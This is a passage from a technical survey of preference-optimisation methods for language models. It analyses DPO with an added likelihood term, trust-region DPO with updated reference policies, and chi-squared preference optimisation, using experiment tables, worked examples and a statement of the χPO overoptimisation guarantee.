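Liu and colleagues tested the chosen-response version on two fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and a Gemma model for two epochs on a smaller mixed dataset. They set η to 0.005 using held-out data and kept the other settings the same as for DPO.

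| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with term | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

The combined loss was ahead on every measure. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 also chose its responses over DPO's, by 56% to 44% for Mistral and 54% to 46% for Gemma. But these comparisons used only 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from 50%.

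The likelihood term added about two points to Mistral's AlpacaEval score, a more substantial gain on its face but much smaller than the gap between two models that both used plain DPO. The publicly released Zephyr model, whose training setup Liu and colleagues followed, scored 13.20% after adjustment for length, eight points below their own DPO run. With only one random seed listed, it is hard to tell how much of the two-point gain came from the loss.

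During training, the chosen responses were noticeably more likely under the combined loss than under DPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in likelihood under DPO to overoptimisation, and treat the smaller fall under the combined loss as evidence that their method works. This inference holds only if falling likelihood reliably indicates declining quality. They measured quality only for the final models and did not plot it against KL, so the experiment cannot confirm that likelihood and quality are linked in this way.

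### A large gain on mathematical reasoning

Pang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They used Llama-2-70b-chat and GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The model generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They then paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

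| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The 11.3-point difference between DPO with and without the term is far too large to be sampling error on a test set of 1,319 problems. Doing the imitation first, as a separate stage, gave no such benefit, so the term has to act during preference training. Pang and colleagues also found that SFT alone raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. DPO alone lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, while the combined loss raised it and the margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing.

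This is the strongest evidence for the term, but the gain may come more from imitation than from reduced overoptimisation. SFT on the chosen solutions beat DPO by 3.4 points without using the rejected solutions. Every chosen solution reached a correct answer, which makes it a good example to copy. A chosen response in a chat dataset may be only the better of two mediocre answers, and copying it would help less.

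The experiment also measures peak accuracy more than the decline after it. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps and picked the best checkpoint using 1,000 held-out problems. They tried four weights for the likelihood term, from 0.25 to 2, and chose 1. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in three further rounds, but each round used newly generated pairs and the latest model as its reference, so these later gains do not measure the effect of the likelihood term alone.

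### Likelihood also falls while the model improves

DPO can be expected to make chosen responses less likely because the reference model has usually already trained on them. If the reference model reproduces their distribution exactly, the average of log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] over chosen responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is zero when π = π_ref and negative for every other policy, so any move away from the reference lowers the average, even if it improves the policy.

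For example, suppose 60% of the chosen responses to a prompt are excellent and 40% are acceptable, and the reference has learned these proportions. A policy that gives the excellent response 90% of the time is better, but its average log-ratio on the chosen responses is 0.6 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.4 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −0.31. The likelihood term would penalise this improvement by 0.31λ.

*From r to Q* (2024) gives this argument and tests it by running DPO with and without prior SFT on the chosen responses. With SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

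Rafailov and colleagues then asked whether the fall in likelihood harms quality. For their summarisation runs, they plotted the win rate against the square root of the forward KL, which they estimated from the fall in likelihood of held-out chosen responses. The win rate first rose as the likelihood fell, and dropped only after a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihood need not be a problem under the standard recipe and is even necessary for improvement.

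These curves weaken the case for using chosen likelihood to measure overoptimisation, but they also suggest how the likelihood term might work. When the reference has learned the distribution of chosen responses, the term is approximately a penalty on forward KL, which is the plot's horizontal axis. The term could therefore keep the policy at an earlier point on the curve without flattening the curve, much as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

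The mathematics results do not fit this account easily, because the likelihood of chosen solutions and accuracy rose together, even after SFT on those solutions. This may be partly because Pang and colleagues tracked training solutions, which a model can memorise, while Rafailov and colleagues used held-out responses. The tasks also differ, since a model scores higher on GSM8K when it becomes more likely to write a correct solution, while a model's summaries can improve by moving away from everything in the dataset.

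### Varying the weight and the number of epochs

Later experiments on chat tasks support a small weight, and not always a positive one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the weighted SFT loss was about as large as the DPO loss when training began, so at 0.03 it was about 6% as large, and the best setting was close to ordinary DPO. *Rethinking DPO* found good behaviour at a weight of 1 in its setup but extreme losses at 10, and argues that a weight small enough to be safe may not fix DPO's faults.

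*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the two losses on AlpacaEval, with mixed results.

| Model | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.66% | 92.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91.67% | 93.52% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 79.63% | 66.50% |

The first two differences are small and in opposite directions. The 13-point loss on OLMo shows that the term can do serious harm with some combinations of model and data. One possible cause is that the chosen responses were worse than what the model could otherwise have learned to write, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

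More epochs make the fall in likelihood worse under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and tracked the chosen responses that had become less likely after one epoch. In the second epoch, 99.99% of them fell further under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO, the paper's alternative. This shows that the fall is avoidable, but not that a likelihood term would prevent it, because SquaredPO changes the penalty on drift and has no SFT term. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used an SFT term in a length-normalised form of DPO and reports that the fall was largely suppressed, but it did not run the same training without the term.

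These experiments vary the weight or the number of epochs, but they do not compare response quality with and without the term at matched KL. That comparison should measure KL in both directions, because the term limits only the forward KL. The policy that writes a single unseen string 99% of the time has a forward KL of at most 4.6. If the reference gives that string a probability of one in a million, the KL averaged over the policy's own samples is 13.6, and it grows without limit as the string becomes rarer. A run with the likelihood term could therefore have a low forward KL even when most of the model's responses are very unlikely under the reference.

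## Updating the reference policy during training: TR-DPO

IPO, conservative DPO and the likelihood term leave the reference policy fixed at the starting model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which lets the reference follow the policy during training. The name comes from optimisation methods that limit each step to a region around the current point. The loss keeps its form, but the log-ratio margin h now measures change from a recent version of the policy rather than from the starting model.

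Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO gives better responses than DPO at the same KL from the original model. This is unexpected, because updating the reference policy allows more drift from the original model, and the fault to be fixed appears when models drift too far. Their results suggest that response quality peaks higher and later than with DPO, but provide little evidence of how steeply it falls after the peak.

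### Soft and hard updates

The soft update follows every training step and mixes a share α of the policy's weights into the reference:

π_ref ← α π + (1 − α) π_ref.

The soft update averages the networks' weights, not their output probabilities. The hard update copies the whole policy into the reference every τ steps. This τ is different from the IPO coefficient called τ above, which Gorbatovski and colleagues write as β, so IPO's target margin becomes 1/(2β). Setting α to zero or making τ longer than the training run gives ordinary DPO.

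The same updates turn IPO into TR-IPO and KTO into TR-KTO. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, scores chosen and rejected responses separately instead of comparing them in pairs.

Updating the reference adds little computing time. On one dataset, DPO training took 4% longer with soft updates and 3% longer with hard ones. But the reference model has to stay in memory, whereas ordinary DPO can compute all the reference probabilities once before training starts.

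### Each reset reopens the margin

On the unanimous pair, IPO with a fixed reference stops at its target margin m. A hard update sets h back to zero, so the policy can move another m. If it reaches the target before every reset, its margin relative to the original model is k·m after k resets. With m = 5, three resets bring the margin to 15. If the original model gave the two responses equal probability and no others were possible, the rejected response's probability falls from 0.7% after one phase to 0.00003% after three. DPO has no target margin, but a reset raises its gradient weight from near zero to 0.5, so a margin that had almost stopped growing grows faster again.

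The extra room can help correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, the original model favoured the rejected response by a log-ratio of 8, and IPO with m = 5 reduced this to 3. After a second phase, the model would favour the chosen response by 2.

Resets also remove the finite limit that DPO places on the margin when labels conflict. With four labels against one and β = 0.1, DPO stops at a margin of 13.9. Three completed phases raise it to 41.6, which DPO would reach in a single phase if the labels were split 64 to 1.

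The closed form for the best policy implies that a phase trained to its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from the normalising constant. After k such phases with the same reward, the factor is exp(kr/β), which a single phase would produce with β/k. Under these conditions, TR-DPO could not reach any policy that DPO couldn't reach with a smaller β. Any advantage must come from the path that training takes, since real runs stop before the optimum and shared weights carry each update over to other responses.

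The example with an unseen third response leads to the same conclusion. The contradictory labels put the minimum at h = 0 relative to whatever the current reference is. If the policy has moved from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the loss is at its minimum of 1.39 both before and after a reset, so no single evaluation of the loss rules out the second policy. After the reset, even an explicit KL penalty against the current reference would be zero at that policy.

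### The curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the expected benefit through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. With s = −βh, the Hessian of the DPO loss is the average of

σ(s) ∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) ∇s ∇sᵀ.

The factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) falls from 0.25 at a reset, where βh = 0, to 0.018 when βh = 4. The factor σ(s) in the other term falls from 0.5 to 0.018 over the same range, so the loss becomes almost flat as training proceeds. DPO often begins by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flat loss then makes this decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference restores enough curvature for training to reverse it.

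They offer this as a hypothesis, and the algebra supports only part of it. The term with ∇s ∇sᵀ adds curvature only in directions that change the margin. Lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so the term is zero in that direction, even right after a reset. The stronger gradient after a reset widens the margin, but the loss does not determine whether it does so by raising the log-probability of the chosen response or by further lowering that of the rejected one.

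The argument also fits the other losses less well. IPO's squared error has a constant second derivative with respect to h, and Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two terms in its Hessian need not shrink. They give no derivation for KTO. They confirmed that larger α and smaller τ keep DPO's gradient weight higher during training, but this shows only that resets affect the weight as intended.

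The change in weights could also help by limiting the influence of wrong labels. In the earlier example of ten similar pairs with one flipped label, DPO's weights let the error outweigh the nine correct labels. Just after a reset, all ten weights are 0.5, so the correct labels have a total weight of 4.5 against 0.5 for the error. This advantage depends on the policy having learned mostly correct preferences. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that noisy data can make the reference unreliable, and that training may then continue in a biased direction.

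### The tree problem with 100 seeds

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the toy tree problem of Rafailov and colleagues, again with a single preference between two demonstrated paths. They repeated each setting with 100 random seeds, which addresses the large variation between runs in the original experiment.

DPO and IPO raised the probability of off-data paths. TR-DPO and TR-IPO, with α = 0.6 or τ = 8, lowered it and made the chosen path more likely. Plain KTO did not move probability off the data in this problem, so TR-KTO had no such shift to correct.

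This is good evidence that moving the reference changes the path of training, at least in a small network. The cause may not be curvature, however, because resets also keep the gradient weight high, so the network keeps receiving strong updates in favour of the chosen path long after DPO's updates have faded. A run with a constant gradient weight and no reference would help distinguish the two explanations. Continued updates in favour of the training label are harmless here because it is the only label, and it is correct and uncontradicted.

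### Wins and losses against a fixed reference

The first language model comparisons used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each TR model's responses with those of its fixed-reference counterpart on 500 test prompts. The table gives TR-DPO's wins and losses on TL;DR summaries, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model size | Soft update, α = 0.6 | Hard update, τ = 512 |
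|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 46.4% to 41.8% | 47.4% to 42.0% |
| 6.9B | 40.0% to 47.8% | 49.4% to 41.0% |
| 12B | 43.8% to 45.0% | 42.0% to 45.6% |

With 500 prompts, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4.2 points. At 6.9 billion parameters, hard updates lead and soft updates trail, each by about two standard errors. Across both tasks, all three losses and all three model sizes, hard updates were ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons and soft updates in 10.

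Gorbatovski and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 after trying eight values of α and up to five of τ on the smallest model. On TL;DR, these settings had p-values of 0.0488 and 0.0491, which is weak evidence after so many attempts. The larger models are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the settings, and soft updates did not perform well on them. Poor settings can also do much worse than DPO. With α = 0.8, the smallest model lost to DPO on TL;DR by 75% to 19%.

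The results for hard updates on TL;DR are difficult to attribute to the method. The training set has 73,396 pairs, so at 128 pairs per batch one epoch takes 573 steps. With τ = 512, the only reset comes 61 steps before the end, and until then TR-DPO is ordinary DPO. If the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, as the listed schedule suggests, it had fallen to 13% of its maximum by then. The last 61 steps would have to account for TR-DPO's whole 8-point lead at 6.9 billion parameters, and for TR-IPO's larger lead of 52.5% to 38.2%.

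A single late reset may have a large effect. In the dialogue task, a TR-KTO run whose only reset came at step 1,024 of about 1,256 lost to KTO by 79% to 12%. But large variation between training runs could also produce such a gap, and Gorbatovski and colleagues report no repeated runs for these comparisons.

Soft updates turn the reference into a moving average of past policies, with an average age of (1 − α)/α steps, which is nine steps for α = 0.1 and less than one step for α = 0.6. A hard update every 64 steps (τ = 64) gives an average age of about 32 steps, so it should be the gentler change. On the dialogue task, however, TR-DPO with α = 0.1 was level with DPO (40% to 38%), while TR-DPO with τ = 64 lost to DPO by 51% to 30%.

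Less frequent mixing would explain the discrepancy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the soft update as running once every T_sync steps rather than after every step. If the experiments used a long interval, α = 0.1 would barely have moved the reference. Either way, a value of α is hard to interpret without the interval between updates.

### Larger gains on AlpacaEval

The largest reported gains come from Llama-3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

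| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The fixed-reference scores come from another paper, by Meng and colleagues, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. Small differences between training pipelines can change scores on this benchmark a lot. In the experiments with a likelihood term, two DPO models trained with nearly the same recipe differed by eight points. For TR-DPO and TR-IPO, the α and τ values in the table were also the best of a sweep scored on AlpacaEval. TR-KTO did better at values other than those in the table, reaching 20.7% with α = 0.6 or τ = 256.

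That sweep is better evidence because its runs share one pipeline. As τ decreased from 256 to 32, TR-DPO's score rose steadily from 20.3% to 27.7%, then fell to 26.4% at τ = 16. More frequent updates helped here, although they had hurt on Pythia. The sweep did not include smaller values of β with a fixed reference, so it can't show whether DPO would have gained as much from drifting further from its reference.

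The results for IPO suggest that extra drift accounts for at least part of the gain. Plain IPO scored four points below plain DPO, as we would expect if its fixed target stopped it too early. With hard updates, the two losses scored almost the same. Just after a reset, both losses have a nearly constant slope, and the Adam optimiser removes most of the difference in size between the slopes. With a reset every 32 steps, TR-DPO and TR-IPO may therefore be nearly the same method.

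On Llama-3-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, DPO and IPO gained less on AlpacaEval, while KTO gained more. Hard updates raised DPO's adjusted AlpacaEval score from 40.3% to 42.8% and KTO's from 33.1% to 41.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, DPO scored 32.6% with a fixed reference and 32.4% with hard updates.

### Quality at the same distance from the original model

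Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dialogue data with several values of β, with and without reference updates, and plotted quality against KL. They always measured KL from the original fine-tuned model, so updating the reference did not make the TR-DPO models appear closer to that model than they were. Most of the other remedies lack an experiment of this kind.

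Quality here is the average of five GPT-4 scores, each from 1 to 10, for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, models trained with fixed and moving references scored similarly. As KL grew, the fixed-reference models began to decline earlier, while the TR models kept improving and reached a higher peak. The pattern held for DPO, IPO and KTO, so even IPO's finite target did not prevent a decline.

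One comparison tests the rule that k phases at β have the same optimum as one phase at β/k. The dialogue run lasts about 1,256 steps, so τ = 512 divides it into three phases. Under the rule, three phases at β = 0.03 should correspond to DPO at β = 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found equal KL at these two settings. The agreement may be partly luck, because the last phase was short and soft updates matched DPO at the same two β values. But TR-DPO's quality scores were clearly higher than DPO's, so resets do more than imitate a smaller β.

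At those settings, both the chosen and the rejected training responses were more likely under TR-DPO than under DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that TR-DPO moved less probability to off-data text, and that preventing this shift matters more than suppressing rejected responses. The inference is plausible and agrees with the tree problem, but it is indirect, because nobody can list all the off-data text a language model could produce and add up its probability.

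The plot shows the position and height of the peak, two of the four measurements that separate flattening from shifting. TR-DPO's peak is later and higher than DPO's, and the greater height means that stopping DPO at a different point in training would not have matched the effect of the resets.

A slower relative fall is not established. Once the peak has moved outwards, a model will do better at any fixed KL beyond the old peak, even if its curve has the same shape. Showing that the curve is flatter would require continuing the TR runs to 1.5 or 2 times their own peak distance. Gorbatovski and colleagues do not rescale distances by each run's peak distance, and they print no values that would let a reader do so.

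The one sign of what happens further out comes from soft updates at β = 0.01, where TR-DPO began to repeat words and its responses became unusually long. At the other settings, it generally wrote shorter responses than DPO at a similar KL. A single failed run isn't enough to estimate the slope of a curve, but it does show that training can still break down in some form when the reference is updated.

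The results for the remaining measurement, sensitivity to settings, are mixed. Small values of β harmed TR-DPO less than DPO in this experiment, but TR-DPO adds a new setting, α or τ, and the comparisons on TL;DR show how much a bad value can worsen results.

The quality scores come from only 150 prompts, which Gorbatovski and colleagues selected for provocative content, whereas they measured KL divergence on the full test set. Answer quality could peak at a different KL divergence on provocative prompts than on ordinary ones. The higher peak therefore needs confirmation on a broader set of prompts, with repeated training runs.

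### Drift from the original model

TR-DPO's reference updates tie the policy to recent versions of itself, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the TR models did best at higher KLs from the original model. Two surveys' descriptions of the method are therefore not quite accurate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes TR-DPO as allowing safe deviation while avoiding overoptimisation, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* credits the updates with preventing excessive divergence.

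When labels conflict, a fixed reference gives the margin a stopping point determined by β and the labels. Frequent resets remove that stopping point, so the total drift depends on the learning rate and how long training lasts. The loss also becomes less informative, because it jumps back to 0.693 after every hard update, however far the policy has moved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* motivates the updates by saying that a growing KL penalty eventually dominates DPO's loss, but on a pair with no conflicting labels the loss contains no such penalty and its gradient shrinks.

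At the tested settings, the extra drift did little damage to other abilities. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama-3-Base averaged 71.2% with DPO and 71.3% with hard updates. Scores on the individual tests vary much more, but some of these tests have so few questions that their scores move in steps of 25 points. All the models failed almost completely against two automated methods for eliciting harmful answers, so these tests could not detect a further loss of safety.

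Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that models can be trained without the original reference policy. On their instruction-following benchmark, SimPO, a loss with no reference policy, scored on average 1.2 points higher than DPO across three models. However, SimPO also averages log-probabilities over response length and adds a target margin, so the higher score may not be due to removing the reference policy.

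A loss of variety in the responses is more likely. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds of IPO in which the policy from one round helps to set the next reference. If the new reference is the latest policy, the advantages of preferred responses add up from round to round, and if the preferences also form a sufficiently consistent ranking, all the probability ends up on the top response. The model then gives the same answer every time. This does not reduce quality if the ranking is right, but if the ranking is wrong, the model repeats the same error. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, smaller values of β gave less varied responses with or without reference updates, and the TR models scored higher at equal variety.

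Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse. Chen, He and colleagues analyse a version whose reference is a weighted geometric average of the latest policy and the original model. With a fixed dataset and a weight of w on the latest policy, the margin converges to 1/(1 − w) times its one-round value, or ten times for a weight of 0.9. TR-DPO's soft update has no such limit, because the original model's share shrinks with every update. At α = 0.6, only 0.01% of it remains after ten updates.

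Their experiments on human ratings agree with the theory. They built several thousand preference tables, each covering four responses, and found that policies became nearly deterministic as the weight on the latest policy grew. The experiments were calculations on small tables rather than training runs of language models, and many rounds assumed fresh comparisons between the policy's own responses, which TR-DPO does not collect.

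Later methods mostly update the reference more slowly. *TUR-DPO* (2026) uses a moving average with a coefficient of 0.995, so under the usual convention the reference lags the policy by about 200 steps on average. Compared with a fixed reference, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.4% to 62.8%, which is well within sampling error, and lowered the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.094 to 0.087. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β for each pair instead.

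*ATLAS* (2026) adds a check that accepts or rejects each proposed reference. Its theory shows that regular updates can help when preferences change over time, because a fixed reference then becomes steadily more out of date. The proof does not cover the check, and its premise does not hold for a fixed set of labels such as TL;DR, where only the policy changes.

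## Chi-squared preference optimisation: changing the link function

The remedies discussed so far use DPO's link function, the logarithm of the ratio of policy to reference probability, in their preference loss. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces it with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as a one-line change to DPO. They also showed that the guarantee for DPO plus a likelihood term can fail without convexity.

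χPO has been proven to resist overoptimisation, and in experiments it held up far better than DPO in long runs and at small β. But the proof relies on a limit on implicit rewards that the loss does not enforce for responses outside the dataset, and most of the experiments used a different link function from the one in the proof.

### What the chi-squared divergence measures

Write ρ for the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The chi-squared divergence is

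D = ½ E[(ρ − 1)²], with y drawn from the reference.

The coverage coefficient C = 1 + 2D is equivalent to D but easier to interpret, because it is the average of ρ over the policy's own samples. KL divergence averages log ρ over the same samples, so it grows much more slowly when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference. If a policy always gives the same response, and that response has probability one half under the reference, C is 2. If the probability is one in a million, C is a million, while the KL divergence is only 13.8.

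C determines how well a reward learned on the reference's samples transfers to another policy. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the reference. A policy's average error is the reference's average of ρ times the error, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most

√C · ε.

For example, suppose a reward model is exact except on one response, which the reference produces once in 10,000 samples and which the model overrates by 1. Then ε is 0.01. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.60 and a C of about 101. Its average error is 0.1, about the largest that this C allows. A policy that spreads its answers over common responses making up half of the reference's probability has a C of 2 and an average error of at most 0.014, even though its KL divergence is slightly higher, at 0.69.

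The inequality also suggests how large a penalty should be. A policy can gain at most √C · ε from errors in the learned reward. With a penalty of βC, the net gain is at most ε² / (4β), however far the policy moves from the reference policy. A KL penalty gives no such limit in general, because C can grow exponentially with KL. Subtracting the possible error from each policy's estimated reward before choosing between policies is known as pessimism, a standard principle for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset.

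*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds that chi-squared regularisation is better than KL in the worst case, but notes that the two divergences differ little if the policy class prevents large deviations from the reference.

### From the divergence to a link function

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) generalised DPO to other measures of drift. An f-divergence is the reference's average of f(ρ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If a policy maximises the average reward minus β times such a divergence, then under certain conditions

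r(x, y) = β f′(ρ) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels between the two responses in a pair, as in DPO, which leaves the loss −log σ(β f′(ρ_w) − β f′(ρ_l)). For KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, so this is the DPO loss.

This earlier work aimed for varied responses, because the usual KL penalty tends to concentrate the policy on a few kinds of response. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes its small experiments on movie reviews and dialogue, which favoured the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a compromise between variety and accuracy. These experiments did not show which divergence best prevents overoptimisation.

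The derivation requires f′ to be invertible, with a domain that excludes zero (*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, 2025). The chi-squared divergence alone fails this condition, because f(z) = ½(z − 1)² gives f′(z) = z − 1, which is defined at zero and equals −1 there. The best policy can therefore give some responses zero probability.

If three responses have equal reference probability and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and β = 0.1, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty always gives the first response. The other two both have a ratio of zero, although their rewards differ by 0.5, so the rewards can't be recovered from the policy's probabilities.

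Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL divergence back in. The sum of the two corresponds to f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its derivative is the new link:

φ(z) = z + log z.

Since log z goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, every response the reference can produce keeps some probability, and the derivation works again. With the link z + γ log z, the guarantee holds for any KL weight γ above 0 and up to 1.

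The χPO loss is then

−log σ(clip[βφ(ρ_w) − βφ(ρ_l)]).

The clip limits the bracketed difference to the range from −2R to 2R, where rewards range from 0 to R. Before clipping, this difference equals β(h + ρ_w − ρ_l), where h is DPO's margin and ρ_w and ρ_l are the two ratios. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor leaves h unchanged but changes ρ_w − ρ_l, unless the two ratios are equal. The null-space argument against losses that depend only on h therefore does not directly apply.

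### How much probability an unseen response can gain

Under the new link, a high reward raises a response's probability much less. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the factor can reach about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026. Both penalties let a response's probability fall by roughly the same factor, up to about exp(R/β).

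In the test case with an unseen third response, y₃, suppose the reference gives y₃ a probability of 1% and the implicit reward of y₃ exceeds that of y₁ and y₂ by at most 1. The highest probability y₃ can reach then depends on β.

| β | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 17.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 93% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.1, the new link prevents y₃ from taking nearly all the probability. At β = 0.01 it does not, because a hundredfold increase is enough to raise y₃ from its reference probability of 1% to nearly 100%. The same increase would raise a response with a reference probability of one in a million only to about one in 10,000.

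However, these limits come from the bound on implicit rewards, not from the loss. With two contradictory labels, the χPO loss is lowest when y₁ and y₂ have equal ratios, whatever the probability of y₃. If the reference is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the reference both have the minimum loss of 1.39.

At β = 0.1, this policy's implicit reward for y₃ exceeds those for the other two responses by 0.6 under DPO's link and by 8.6 under χPO's. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.6 is plausible but 8.6 is impossible. A search limited to policies with plausible implicit rewards would therefore exclude (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) under χPO but keep it under DPO.

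Huang and colleagues assume such a limit for every prompt and every pair of responses. The clip cannot enforce this limit because it acts only on the pairs in the dataset. They acknowledge that removing policies that violate the limit may be difficult in practice. They also analyse χ²-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model and evaluates a chi-squared penalty on the policy's own distribution. That penalty would respond directly to a rise in the probability of y₃, but the method is more complex than DPO.

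On the unanimous pair, the clip stops the margin from growing. With R = 1, the loss falls to 0.127 when the implicit reward gap reaches 2, and is flat beyond that point. If the two responses have equal reference probability and no others exist, the gap reaches 2 at h ≈ 18 for β = 0.1, when the rejected response has a probability of about 0.0000015%. Because the loss is flat, it does not pull an overshooting policy back as IPO and cDPO do. The clip also removes the gradient when the model prefers the rejected response by a gap of more than 2. This limits the influence of wrong labels, but also prevents training from correcting the model's confident mistakes.

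### When both ratios fall below one

The added term matters most for responses that have become more likely than under the reference. A response's implicit reward increases with its log-probability at a rate of β(1 + ρ), compared with β under DPO. This rate is 11β at ρ = 10, 2β at ρ = 1, where training starts, and 1.01β at ρ = 0.01.

If both responses in a pair have ratios below one, ρ_w − ρ_l lies between −1 and 1, so the term changes the implicit reward gap by less than β. For example, if the ratios are e⁻⁵ for the chosen response and e⁻²⁵ for the rejected one, DPO's margin is 20 and the new term adds 0.007, so χPO is nearly the same as DPO for such a pair.

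Ratios this small are easy to reach. A 100-token response whose log-probability falls by 0.05 per token has a ratio of e⁻⁵, and DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Huang and colleagues had to guard their code against numerical underflow at very negative log-ratios, which suggests that χPO also produces ratios this small, at least for some responses.

Whether both responses become less likely depends on the path of training. At β = 0.1, starting from the reference, χPO can create an implicit reward gap of 1 by raising the chosen response's log-probability by 2.2 or by lowering the rejected response's by 9. DPO needs a change of 10 in either case. The new link function therefore makes raising the chosen response's probability a far more effective way to widen the gap, which could keep that probability from falling. But shared weights may still lower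 both probabilities, and once they have, the ratio term contributes almost no gradient to reverse the decline.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead multiply each pair's loss by ρ_w · ρ_l, with a limit on large weights. The pair in the example would get a weight of e⁻³⁰ and practically drop out of training.

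They argue that DPO's loss contains a squared-margin term that acts like a KL penalty only near the reference. In a problem with four actions, this term's gradient nearly aligned with the KL gradient at large β, but the alignment fell quickly as β shrank and could turn negative. The weights restore the alignment by making the training pairs approximate samples from the current policy. χPO instead keeps every pair at full weight and changes how the policy's probabilities translate into reward.

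### The guarantee

Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and π̂ the policy that minimises the χPO loss on n preference pairs. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison policy π* satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C* L / n) + βC* + V² e^(4R) L / (βn).

Here C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, V is the limit on implicit reward gaps, L is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class divided by δ, and ≲ leaves out constant factors.

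The term βC* is the price of caution, because the penalty also discourages good policies that differ from the reference. The last term is the error from overoptimisation, which grows as β shrinks. The best β for a given π* balances the two and leaves

V e^(2R) √(C* L / n).

χPO does almost as well as any policy that the reference policy's samples cover well, even if the class also contains policies that they cover badly. The corresponding results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

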